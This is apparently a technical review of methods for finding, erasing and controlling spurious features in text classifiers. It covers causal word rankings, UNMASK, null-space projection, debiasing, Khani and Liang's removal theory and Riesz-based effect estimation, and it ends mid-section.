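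The numerator in both formulas is the word's average effect in that context, so redundancy can reduce both quantities too. The table applies the formulas to invented probabilities for "excellent" in three kinds of review.

| Rest of the review | p₀ | p₁ | Effect | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clear opinion | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Full of praise | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
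| Full of complaints | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.16 |

PN is low when the rest of the review is full of praise, and PS is low when it is full of complaints. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and select the words most strongly associated with each label.
2. For each word, estimate p₁ and p₀ from the context.
3. Use the sign of the estimated ATE to decide whether the word is positive or negative. Negative words have mirror-image formulas.
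4. For a positive word, average PN over the positive texts and PS over the negative ones. For a negative word, do the reverse.
5. Rank the words by αPN + βPS, where α and β are chosen weights. Treat the top k% as causal and the rest as spurious.
6. Train a new classifier with an added *contrastive* term, which compares its internal representation of a text with its representations of edited copies.

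The paper illustrates the last step with "The salads at Carl are so disgusting". Hiding "Carl" should leave the representation nearly unchanged, while hiding "disgusting" should change it a lot. The printed formula for the contrastive term is

sim(g(s), g(s∖W_sp)) − sim(g(s), g(s∖W_c)),

where g gives the representation, sim measures similarity, and W_sp and W_c are the spurious and causal words. Training minimises this term, which would make the classifier more sensitive to "Carl" and less sensitive to "disgusting". The signs are presumably a misprint.

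Step 4 raises a more serious doubt. It averages PN over positive texts, where PN tends to be low because other praise is common, and PS over negative texts, where PS tends to be low because complaints are common. The mathematics therefore gives little reason to expect the ranking to avoid the redundancy problem, so the case for the ranking depends on the experiments.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on food reviews, full IMDB film reviews and SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. They trained three kinds of neural network on each dataset and tested them on the other two, which made 18 tests. In each test, they compared their method with an ordinary network and four methods based on causal effects. Their method was the most accurate in 14 tests, second in three and third in one. It beat the ordinary network by about two percentage points on average, with gains from 0.1 to 4.9.

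It was also the most accurate in all nine tests on the dataset it was trained on. This is a little surprising, because ignoring spurious correlations should not help much when the test texts contain the same correlations. The contrastive term may improve training in some general way, so the accuracy gains do not by themselves show that the method identified the right words.

The researchers avoided this problem by testing the word ranking directly. They had a language model label words as causal or not and checked its labels by hand. Their ranking agreed with these labels better than the rankings from the causal-effect methods did, and its AUC on SST-2 was above 0.8 with one of the networks.

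An earlier workshop paper, *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives less encouraging results. It used the words that Wang and Culotta's annotators had labelled. For each dataset, it removed as many words as the annotators had labelled spurious and reported what share of the removed words had that label. The second column shows the share expected from removing labelled words at random.

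| Dataset | Random choice | ATE | PN and PS | ATE with word classifier | PN and PS with word classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.34 | 0.348 | 0.393 | 0.315 | 0.461 |
| Kindle reviews | 0.54 | 0.445 | 0.454 | 0.370 | 0.412 |
| Toxic comments | 0.39 | 0.421 | 0.289 | 0.553 | 0.632 |
| Toxic tweets | 0.62 | 0.625 | 0.611 | 0.736 | 0.750 |

Without a word classifier, PN and PS did slightly better than the ATE on the two sentiment datasets and worse on the two toxicity datasets. With a word classifier trained on human labels, they did better on all four. But when the method chose only among labelled words, no version beat random choice on Kindle reviews, and the versions without a word classifier were close to random on film reviews and tweets. The human labels seem to have contributed at least as much as the choice of causal measure.

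Keeping words with a high PN or a high PS also implies a different idea of spuriousness from that of Joshi and colleagues, whose measure uses only PS. Under their measure, a word with a PN of 0.8 and a PS of 0.1 is highly spurious. With equal weights, the combined ranking places that word above one with a PN and a PS of 0.3 each, and may well treat it as causal. This suits a necessary word like "not", but the procedure can't reliably estimate PN and PS for "not" because the word violates monotonicity. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that negation words are a limitation. Step 3 uses the sign of a word's estimated ATE to choose the formulas, but that sign is nearly random when the word's effects cancel out.

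### Patterns proposed by a language model

The methods above test single words. *UNMASK*, published in August 2026, also tests patterns such as high word overlap between a premise and a hypothesis. A language model, GPT-4o, proposes the patterns and writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and GPT-4o corrects it if necessary.

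GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns from 5,000 MultiNLI examples, and 172 were left after the system removed duplicates and faulty code. Pairing each pattern with each of the three labels gives 516 pairs to test. If no pair were correlated, about 26 would still pass a test at the 5% level by chance. The system therefore applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the pairs that pass. It runs these tests on 70% of the examples, repeats them on the other 30%, and keeps only the pairs that pass both times.

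Ten patterns remained after further filtering and ranking. They included three versions of word overlap, which were associated with entailment, and negation in the hypothesis, which was associated with contradiction.

The next stage tests whether a trained classifier relies on each pattern. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited text without being told the original label. The researchers count a classifier as exploiting a pattern if removing it lowers the predicted probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

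By this test, BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa exploited six. Removing word overlap lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points, and removing negation lowered the probability of contradiction by about 8 points. The test did not find that either network exploited the pattern with the strongest correlation, in which the premise contains a word like "always" and the hypothesis contains one like "never". The researchers conclude that a network does not necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. This is true in general, but the example is weak support for it, because the average drop was 7.4 points and the test used only 27 edited pairs.

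A reviewer checked 100 of the edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label and 98 had removed the pattern. But a pattern can remain in the text even when the code no longer detects it. In the paper's own example, GPT-4o changes a hypothesis that says "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form" to one that says they "cannot use" it. The code for negation doesn't include "cannot", so it treats the negation as removed. When a text contains several patterns, the system also usually removes them together, so the measured drop may overstate the effect of any one of them.

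### Patterns that belong to the definition of the label

*UNMASK* has to separate accidental patterns from those that are part of what the label means. Apart from the instruction to GPT-4o, its main safeguard is to discard any pattern found in more than 90% of the texts with the associated label. But how often a pattern appears is a poor test of whether it is part of the label's meaning. One word-overlap pattern appears in 88.5% of entailments and is narrowly kept, while an insult can be central to what "toxic" means and still appear in a small share of toxic comments.

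That is what happened with CivilComments, a large collection of online comments. One of the ten patterns the system selected was the presence of derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing these words lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 66.8 points, the largest effect of any pattern. Since the edited comments were supposed to remain toxic, BERT may rely too heavily on familiar insults, though this result doesn't show that "idiot" is irrelevant to whether a comment is toxic.

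Sentiment words gave the opposite result. The system selected patterns such as the presence of "excellent" or "superb", but BERT exploited none of the five that the system could test on SST-2 and none of the eight on IMDB, with average drops of only 0.26 and 0.67 points. The researchers regard this as the correct outcome because sentiment words express what the task measures. But insults also express what a toxicity classifier measures, and the same test did flag them.

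Redundancy could also explain the small drops. An edit that removes "excellent" must keep the review favourable, so the edited review must contain some other sign of approval. A classifier that relies heavily on "excellent" could still recognise that sign and give nearly the same prediction. The small drops therefore don't show that BERT ignores "excellent", or that the system can tell meaningful words from accidental ones.

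The patterns can still be useful for training. The researchers used them to divide the training data into groups and make classifiers depend less on them. With the best method, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.41% to 64.99%. On CivilComments, they measured accuracy separately on toxic and non-toxic comments about eight identities, and the lowest of these 16 figures rose from 58.97% to 71.84%. An earlier study that relied on hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1%. Six of the ten patterns contained identity terms, although nobody had specified which identities to look for.

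### What each method takes from human judgement

The most direct way to measure a word's effect is to replace it using a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks, and have people label the results. Joshi and colleagues did this in a small trial. The method requires no matching or assumption of monotonicity, but people must label every edited text, and the replacements may be too similar to the original. In "a ___, wonderful film", for example, the model is likely to fill the blank with more praise.

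| Method | What people decide | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Infilling and relabelling | The label of every edited text | The replacements are suitable |
| Wang and Culotta | Whether each of 113 to 264 words per dataset is spurious | Other words follow the same pattern |
| Cheng and colleagues | The original labels and the cut-off k | Each word pushes the label in only one direction |
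| *UNMASK* | The original labels and a description of the task | Language models can recognise irrelevant patterns and preserve labels |

Judging words takes much less work than judging texts. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta automatically replaced causal words with their antonyms and reversed the labels, so "a free book that sounded boring" became "a free book that sounded interesting", labelled positive. When a person named about 50 causal words, the resulting classifier was about as accurate as one trained with 1,700 reviews that people had edited by hand. This method assumes that the antonym reverses the label, which is reasonable for "boring" but less so for a word in a long review with mixed opinions.

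A method that needs less human input can still depend just as much on judgement. *UNMASK* needs no labelled words, but its instructions to GPT-4o define what counts as irrelevant, and GPT-4o selects the patterns that fit that definition.

The difference matters most for disputed words such as "not". Wang and Culotta's method would treat "not" however the annotators judged it, and Cheng and colleagues' formulas do not apply to it. *UNMASK* lists negation as a spurious pattern and then keeps only the edits that preserve the label, so it discards the edits that would show that negation affects the label. Infilling and relabelling keeps those edits, so Joshi and colleagues could find a high PN for negation.

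## Why removing a feature can lower accuracy and robustness

People usually look for spurious features to remove them. They can delete words from every text, erase the information from a network's internal representation, or balance the training data so that the feature no longer predicts the label. Removal can make a classifier worse for two reasons. A necessary feature such as "not" works in combination with other words, and removing it can destroy those combinations. An irrelevant feature such as "Spielberg" can still affect how a classifier handles cases that a small training set doesn't cover, and sometimes it improves the results.

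### Deleting "not"

Deleting "not" from the four reviews "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" leaves two that read "good", one positive and one negative, and two that read "bad", also one positive and one negative. No classifier can then get more than half of them right, even though "not" alone did not predict the label.

Removing negation lowers accuracy less when negation is rarer, but the added errors are still in the texts that contained it. In one version of Eisenstein's restaurant reviews, a classifier without the negation can still get 80% right by using the adjective, but it gets every negated review wrong. Its accuracy drops further if customers elsewhere use more negation, so removing a feature that many researchers call spurious makes this classifier less robust to a change of setting.

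### Erasing a feature from a network

Some features can't be deleted from a text. Word overlap, for example, is a relation between two sentences, and no single word contains it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed removing such features from the representation instead, meaning the list of numbers that a network computes from a text before its last layer turns them into a prediction. Their method, *iterative null-space projection*, has four steps:

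1. Train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from the representation whether a text has the feature.
2. Subtract from each representation its component along the direction the probe uses, so that the probe gives every text the same score.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common answer.
4. Retrain the network's last layer for the original task, using the altered representations.

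If w is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1, each round replaces a representation x with x − (w·x)w. Suppose a representation has two numbers, the first carrying the task information and the second the unwanted feature. A probe that uses only the second number has w = (0, 1), so the round changes (1, 2) to (1, 0), which removes the unwanted feature and keeps the task information intact.

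For a yes-or-no feature, each round removes one direction. Real representations have hundreds of numbers and spread a feature over many directions, so one round is seldom enough. The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers. When Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from a set of word representations, a linear classifier's accuracy at detecting it fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

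### Word overlap and exclamation marks

Joshi and colleagues used this method to compare an irrelevant feature with a necessary one. They created the irrelevant feature by editing MultiNLI so that 25% of the hypotheses ended in "!!" and 90% of those had the neutral label. The necessary feature was word overlap, which MultiNLI already contains. They counted overlap as high if more than 80% of the words in the hypothesis also appeared in the premise.

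They trained RoBERTa-large on subsets of the data in which the feature and the label were independent, then applied null-space projection to its 1,024-dimensional representation. After each round they measured how well a probe could still detect the feature and how well a linear classifier could still do the inference task.

At around 300 rounds, the probe's accuracy at detecting overlap dropped sharply, and task accuracy on the minority group dropped with it. Erasing "!!" had no significant effect on task accuracy. The paper's appendix plots the accuracies but does not tabulate them. In those plots, erasing overlap also lowered average accuracy over all examples, but by less than accuracy on the minority group. Erasing negation left task accuracy much higher than erasing overlap did, until it fell suddenly.

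The minority group consists of pairs with high overlap and no entailment, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" followed by "The doctor paid the actor". Suppose 80 of 100 high-overlap pairs are entailments. A classifier that always answers "entailment" gets those 80 right and the 20 minority pairs wrong. People remove the overlap feature mainly to improve accuracy on those 20. If accuracy on them falls, the classifier is less robust as well as less accurate, because it does worse on the pairs where the shortcut fails. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a network without the feature may mainly fit the easier majority examples and do worse on the others.

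They argue that the drop occurs because erasing the information that the words match also erases its combination with information about grammar. A network needs this combination to tell a sentence from its reversal.

This is plausible, but projecting out a feature need not remove its combinations with other features. Suppose a network represents each of the four reviews above by three numbers, each 1 or −1: one for the adjective, one for negation, and their product, which gives the sentiment. A probe for negation would use only the second number. Projecting it out would not change the product, so the network could still classify "not bad" as praise. The combination disappears only if the network stores it in directions that also help a probe detect the feature. The results suggest that this happened with overlap, but they don't show that it always does.

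The "!!" is also an imperfect comparison. It was inserted based only on the label, whereas pairs with high overlap differ from other pairs in many ways, so erasing overlap may also erase information correlated with it. A naturally occurring irrelevant feature, such as a film title, would have been a fairer comparison.

### When the erasing method does the damage

A drop in accuracy after erasure can also come from the probe. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe may use task-relevant information even when the unwanted feature alone would be enough for perfect accuracy.

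In the two-number representation, a text with the unwanted feature could be at (1, 1) and a text without it at (−1, −1). A probe that uses only the second number separates them, with each text at a distance of 1 from the boundary. A probe that uses both numbers equally also separates them, at a distance of about 1.41. Common training methods favour the larger distance, so the trained probe also uses the task information.

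Suppose such a probe has the direction w = (0.6, 0.8). Projection then turns the text (1, 2) into (−0.32, 0.24), which reverses the sign of the task information, and turns (1, −1) into (1.12, −0.84), which keeps the sign. The two texts had the same task information and differed only in the unwanted feature. A classifier that uses only the first number ignored that feature before projection, but now gives the two texts different answers.

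Kumar and colleagues confirmed this by training classifiers only on examples with the same value of the feature, so the classifiers could not have been using it. One was a RoBERTa model that predicted whether MultiNLI hypotheses contradict their premises, and the feature to erase was the presence of negation words. They kept the last layer fixed and ran null-space projection on datasets with different correlations between negation and contradiction. Accuracy fell to the level of random guessing in every case except the one with no correlation. A fall in accuracy is therefore not evidence that a classifier was using the feature.

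Stopping early doesn't reliably prevent the problem. Kumar and colleagues tested erasure on an artificial task, finding sentences that contain a number word. They made sentence length correlate with the label, then erased it in rounds. At one level of correlation, accuracy began to drop at about the seventh round. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure began.

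Ravfogel and colleagues' own experiments also suggest that erasure can remove task information. They predicted the sentiment of tweets while erasing the writer's race, as inferred from dialect. They varied the share of positive tweets that came from Black writers and reversed the proportions for negative tweets.

| Share of positive tweets by Black writers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
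| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.67 |

Some loss of accuracy is expected in the lower rows, because race predicted sentiment in those datasets and the classifier could no longer use it. But accuracy should still have been near the 0.75 that the method achieved on balanced data. It fell well below that, so the method probably removed some information about sentiment too.

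This explanation fits the overlap result less well. Joshi and colleagues had already made overlap independent of the label, and the classifier of Kumar and colleagues avoided collapse only under that condition. The number of rounds is a more plausible cause. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of null-space projection with a single projection along the difference between two average representations. In experiments on gender in word representations, the single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the remaining information less. Three hundred rounds may therefore remove much more information than the feature itself.

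### Balancing the data instead

Balancing leaves the feature in the text and removes only its correlation with the label. Joshi and colleagues tested whether this makes a classifier equally accurate with and without the feature. They trained RoBERTa-large only on high-overlap pairs, with all three labels equally common, and tested it on pairs with less than 20% overlap. They then did the reverse and ran the same kind of test with "!!".

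Accuracy hardly depended on whether an example contained "!!", but the network trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments. A learned shortcut can't explain this, because the network had seen no correlation between overlap and the label. High-overlap and low-overlap pairs require different knowledge. Recognizing that "It stayed cold for the whole week" entails "It stayed cold for the entire week" requires knowing that "whole" and "entire" are synonyms, while recognizing that "He lives in the northern part of Canada" entails "He stays in a cold place" requires knowing some geography, which the network doesn't learn from pairs like the first.

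The test is harsher than ordinary balancing, which keeps both groups in the training set. Joshi and colleagues accept that balancing generally helps even with necessary features, and they attribute this to the extra weight it gives to rare and difficult combinations, such as a double negation in a favourable review. On this account, the classifier improves by learning more about how "not" works rather than by learning to ignore it.

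That account also explains an odd result from 2021. Mendelson and Belinkov found that training methods meant to reduce a network's reliance on a spurious feature made it easier to tell from the network's representation which texts had the feature. Joshi and colleagues measured this for three features using *compression*, which is higher when the feature is easier to identify from the representation.

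| Training method | Word overlap | Negation | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.5 | 2.6 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling | 3.6 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 2.9 | 48.5 |
| Group DRO | 4.7 | 2.8 | 14.7 |

Subsampling drops examples until the feature and the label are independent. Product of experts and debiased focal loss give less weight to examples whose labels the feature already predicts. Group DRO focuses training on the group with the highest error.

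After debiasing, overlap and negation were as easy to extract as before, or easier. A network has to detect the "not" to understand "not good", so a probe can still find it. Subsampling and group DRO reduced the compression of "!!" by more than two thirds, as Joshi and colleagues expected, but debiased focal loss raised it slightly. Their statement that debiasing makes the irrelevant feature harder to extract therefore does not hold for every method. Even after subsampling, a probe detected "!!" with 97.7% accuracy.

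Extractability is therefore a poor test of whether debiasing has worked. It penalises networks for keeping necessary information about "not". A network can also encode a feature without using it in its predictions.

### How an irrelevant feature can help

Removing a feature can hurt even when it adds no information about the label that the other features lack. The loss of combinations can't explain this, but Khani and Liang (2020) found another mechanism in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. In their setting, the label and the spurious feature are each a noiseless weighted sum of some *core features*. Removing the spurious feature leaves the core features intact, so no information about the label is lost.

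There are fewer training examples than core features, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Such a model is *overparameterized*. Training tends to produce the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, and including a spurious feature can change which fit that is.

Their smallest example has two core features and one spurious feature. In toxicity detection, the core features could be the numbers of insults and threats in a comment, and the spurious feature could be the number of identity words. The true toxicity score is 2 × insults + 2 × threats, and the number of identity words equals insults + α × threats. The only training comment contains one insult, no threats and one identity word, so its score is 2.

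| Model | Weight on insults | Weight on threats | Weight on identity words | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without identity words | 2 | 0 | – | 4 |
| With identity words | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Both models fit the training comment, and the second has the smaller sum of squared weights because it divides the weight between two features. They differ on a new comment that has one threat, no insults, α identity words and a true score of 2. The model without identity words predicts 0 because it gives threats no weight, while the other predicts α.

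If α is 1, the model with identity words predicts 1, which is closer to the truth than 0. If α is 5, it predicts 5, which is further from the truth than 0. Removing the identity words makes predictions for threats worse whenever α is between 0 and 4. In that range, the link between identity words and toxicity in familiar comments carries over to unfamiliar ones at a reasonably similar strength.

The same removal can also help some comments and hurt others. In a second example, Khani and Liang add a third core feature, again with a true weight of 2, and choose a spurious feature that gives the full model effective weights of 2, 2 and −2. Without the spurious feature, the weights are 2, 0 and 0. Removal therefore increases the error on comments that vary mostly in the second feature and reduces it on those that vary mostly in the third. (The paper's text states the two groups the wrong way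 round, but its figures imply this.)

### Balanced data and other spurious features

Khani and Liang prove that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the data is balanced so that the feature and the label are independent. Balancing equalises the number of examples in each group, but the weight a model gives to a feature also depends on what else is in those examples.

The example below applies their formula for this weight to a small balanced dataset of four training comments. Each comment has one cue that no other comment shares, such as a particular insult or courtesy, and the cue's strength is how often it occurs. The identity word is coded as 1 if present and −1 if absent, and the label is coded as 1 if toxic and −1 if not.

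| Comment | Strength of cue | Identity word | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Half of the comments with the identity word are toxic, as are half of those without it. Because the cues in C and D are stronger, a model can fit those comments with small weights on the cues. In A and B the cues are weaker, so the identity word saves more there. For cues of strength c, the formula for its weight becomes

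w = Σ(s·y/c²) / (1 + Σ(s²/c²)) = 1.5/3.5 ≈ 0.43,

where s is the identity word and y the label. The weight is positive although the two are uncorrelated.

Suppose the test set contains C and D again, along with two comments that have unfamiliar cues: E, a toxic comment with the identity word, and F, a non-toxic one without it. This set is balanced too. Both models predict C and D perfectly. The model without the identity word predicts 0 for both E and F, while the model with it predicts 0.43 for E and −0.43 for F. Removing the identity word therefore raises the total squared error from about 0.65 to 2.

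If the familiar comments were A and B, and the unfamiliar ones had the opposite pairing, removal would help. The relation between the identity word and the label is the same in both test sets, so nobody can tell from that relation alone whether removal will increase the error. The proof shows that both outcomes are possible, but not how often either occurs in real text.

Removing one spurious feature can also increase a model's reliance on another. Suppose the only training comment has a label of 2 and contains one core feature and two spurious features, each with a value of 1. The smallest weights that fit are 2/3 for each feature. After one spurious feature is removed, the other two features need weights of 1 each, so the model relies 50% more on the remaining spurious feature. A developer who deletes "gay" from every comment could therefore make a classifier more sensitive to "Muslim".

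### Comments and photographs

Khani and Liang then ran experiments on real data that did not meet their theoretical assumptions. For toxicity classification, they trained logistic regression on 500 of about 11,000 Wikipedia comments containing any of 17 identity terms, and repeated the experiment 50 times. Replacing the identity terms with a neutral token lowered average accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%.

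The differences between groups shrank much more. The largest gap in accuracy between any two identity terms fell from 70.1 to 28.4 points among toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 among non-toxic ones. Accuracy changed the most for comments mentioning "gay", rising by 19 points for the non-toxic ones and falling by 40 for the toxic ones. A moderator might well accept a one-point drop in average accuracy to stop flagging people who say they are gay, but missing many more attacks on them is a serious drawback.

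Some of the lost accuracy has causes other than the mechanism in the theory. Khani and Liang found that some comments are toxic when they mention one group but not another, so the identity term matters to the correct label. Other comments had prejudiced labels; raters had marked "username is gay" as toxic, for example. Removing the term makes a classifier more likely to label that comment non-toxic, which is correct but counts as an error against the recorded label.

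The second experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. A small neural network was trained on 1,000 labelled photographs to predict whether the person was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was whether they were wearing earrings. The last column of the table is for a remedy called self-training.

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the earrings feature | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with self-training |
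|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

Removing the feature lowered accuracy for the groups in which earrings and lipstick go together and raised it for the other two. Wang and Culotta saw the same pattern when they removed words such as "spielberg" from sentiment classifiers. When Joshi and colleagues erased word overlap, however, the minority group lost the most accuracy. An irrelevant feature mostly helps with the examples that fit its correlation, so removing it usually improves accuracy for the minority, whereas a necessary feature also helps with the exceptions.

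Removal also gave complete protection against changes in the feature. Khani and Liang measured *robust accuracy*, the share of examples a model classifies correctly whatever value the spurious feature takes. Removing the feature raised robust accuracy from 66.7% to 82.5% on the photographs and from 74.9% to 89.0% on the comments. Without the feature, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. Removing an irrelevant feature can therefore lower robustness only to other kinds of change.

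In one such case, the network was given hair colour as a second spurious feature. Removing it lowered robust accuracy against changes in earrings from 68.5% to 66.7%, and accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick from 37.0% to 33.3%. The effect is modest but in the direction the theory predicts.

How much removal hurts performance also depends on the amount of training data. In a third experiment, on pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the models with and without the spurious feature narrowed as the training set grew. With more examples, fewer core features are missing from the training data, so the spurious feature has less to compensate for.

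### Self-training as a remedy

Self-training is meant to keep the benefit of the spurious feature without needing it at prediction time. A first model learns from the labelled texts with the feature and predicts labels for many unlabelled texts. A second model then learns from both sets without the feature.

In the example with insults and threats, the first model's prediction for an unlabelled comment rises by α for every threat, because of the identity words that come with threats. The second model learns this as a weight of α on threats, so it makes the same predictions as the first model on ordinary comments, but adding or deleting an identity word no longer changes its predictions. Khani and Liang prove that the two models' predictions always match in the linear setting, given enough unlabelled data.

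The second model therefore makes the same mistakes as the first. If α is 5, it will overestimate the toxicity of threats by just as much. In the CelebA experiment, it did better than the theory implies. It recovered most of the lost average accuracy and still did almost as well on the two minority groups as the network without the earrings feature. On the toxic comments, it raised accuracy only from 89.0% to 89.6%, presumably because some of the identity terms did affect the labels.

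The method depends on the other features being enough to reconstruct the spurious one, so it can't be expected to work when the removed feature is necessary. If "not" is deleted, for example, a second model is given "good" with a positive predicted label in some reviews and a negative one in others, with nothing in the remaining text to distinguish the two cases.

### Evidence from newer models

These experiments used old models, RoBERTa-large from 2019 and a logistic regression toxicity classifier. Research from 2025 and 2026 supports parts of the findings on newer language models, but it uses different features and tasks, so it does not repeat the overlap and "!!" comparison or the self-training experiment.

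Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) ran the closest test of removal in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, comparing two existing methods, SAL and LEACE, with their own, SPLICE. All three prevent any linear classifier from detecting a feature, but only SPLICE preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label. They tested the methods on biographies, erasing gender while predicting whether someone was a professor, and on toxic comments in three languages, erasing the language.

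The stronger the correlation between the erased feature and the label in training, the further SAL and LEACE fell behind SPLICE, on average and in the worst group. The test sets had no such correlation, so the loss of a useful shortcut can't explain the difference. But Holstege and colleagues prove that retraining the last layer without a penalty on large weights leads to the same predictions with all three methods. A better projection can make the remaining information easier for a classifier to use, but it can't restore information that erasure removed.

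They also tested Llama models, which generate text, on prompts about people's occupations. They wanted to erase stereotypes, such as the association of plumbers with men, but keep facts about gender, such as that a waitress is a woman. All three methods greatly reduced the influence of stereotypes on the choice between "he" and "she". The table shows the influence of the facts, measured as the factor by which a one-unit rise in the factual score for maleness multiplies the odds of "he".

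| Model | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SAL and LEACE weakened the legitimate evidence in every model. SPLICE also changed it, strengthening it in the two Llama 2 models and weakening it in Llama 3. Even Llama 3, which dates from 2024, is far behind current models.

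The recent evidence on negation still comes from BERT. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used LEACE to erase a single direction associated with negation from one of BERT's middle layers, and accuracy on one task dropped from 59% to 45.7%. This makes it less likely that the harm from erasing negation comes only from removing hundreds of directions.

Null-space projection has been less thorough on newer models. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters still contained a signal of whether an answer was correct after 32 rounds of projection. The AUC for detecting it fell from above 0.9 to between 0.72 and 0.75, where 0.5 would mean complete removal. RLACE, another erasure method, lowered the AUC to about 0.5 in all three models. These results show how completely each method erases a signal, but the signal here, correctness, is not a spurious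 feature.

Erasing an irrelevant feature can also help. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) describes a search for matching summaries of Swiss court cases in different languages. A summary's language is irrelevant to which case it describes, but it affected how the search system measured the similarity between two summaries. Erasing the language feature improved the results for every language pair and model, except in one instance where they were already perfect.

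Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied the theory of linear models trained with a penalty on large weights. To measure reliance on a spurious feature, they combined the spurious part of one example with the core part of another and checked whether the prediction still followed the first example's label. With enough data and no penalty, the models showed essentially no reliance on the spurious feature. But the penalty that gave the lowest error on data like the training data always left some reliance, and a slightly larger penalty would have increased it. A developer who tunes a classifier for accuracy on a standard test set may therefore be selecting for some reliance on spurious features. Their experiments used artificial data and images, so the result has yet to be checked on text.

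## How much influence a feature should have

A score such as "8/10" helps a classifier with some film reviews and misleads it on others. Bansal and Sharma (2023) give an example of each in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*. One review is negative overall but contains a high rating, which could make a classifier label it positive. The other is ambiguously worded, so its "8/10" is a useful clue to the reviewer's opinion. Deleting every rating would help the classifier with the first review but remove that clue from the second.

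They propose adjusting a feature's influence instead of either keeping or removing the feature. Its influence is the average change in the classifier's predicted probability when someone switches the feature on without changing the rest of the text. This should equal the feature's true effect on the label, called its average treatment effect (ATE). If a high rating makes a review 20 percentage points more likely to be positive, it should raise the predicted probability by 20 points. Removing a feature's influence is therefore correct only if its true effect is zero.

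### Estimating the effect

A *direct* estimate of a feature's effect is made by training a classifier and comparing its predictions for each text with and without the feature. This estimate is inaccurate when the feature is correlated with the rest of the text. The table shows 200 invented reviews, and its last two columns are for a classifier that has learned to use only the rating.

| Prose | High rating | Reviews | Share positive | Predicted share | Weight |
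|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | yes | 90 | 90% | 84% | 1.11 |
| Favourable | no | 10 | 70% | 16% | −10 |
| Unfavourable | yes | 10 | 30% | 84% | 10 |
| Unfavourable | no | 90 | 10% | 16% | −1.11 |

The rating raises the share of positive reviews by 20 percentage points in both kinds of prose, so its true effect is 0.20. But 84% of all reviews with a high rating are positive, compared with 16% of those without one, so the direct estimate, which is the difference between these shares, is 0.68.

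A standard correction uses the *propensity* p, the probability that a text has the feature given everything else in it. Here p is 0.9 for favourable prose and 0.1 for unfavourable prose. The correction multiplies each of the classifier's errors (the label minus the prediction) by 1/p if the text has the feature and by −1/(1 − p) if it doesn't. The average weighted error is −0.48, and adding it to 0.68 gives the correct 0.20.

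The 20 reviews whose ratings don't fit their prose account for nearly all of this correction, because their weights are nine times as large as the others. The result is therefore sensitive to errors in the estimated propensities. If a network estimated the propensity for unfavourable prose at 0.05 instead of 0.10, the weight of 10 would become 20 and the estimate would fall to −0.07. Real text contains much smaller propensities. For example, Bansal and Sharma point out that a comment about a happy event almost never includes the word "kill".

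### The Riesz estimator

They instead train a network to produce the weights directly. This approach relies on the Riesz representation theorem from functional analysis. The theorem guarantees that each text has a weight α such that, for any reasonably well-behaved function f, the average of αf equals the average of f(with) − f(without), where "with" and "without" are the versions of the text with and without the feature.

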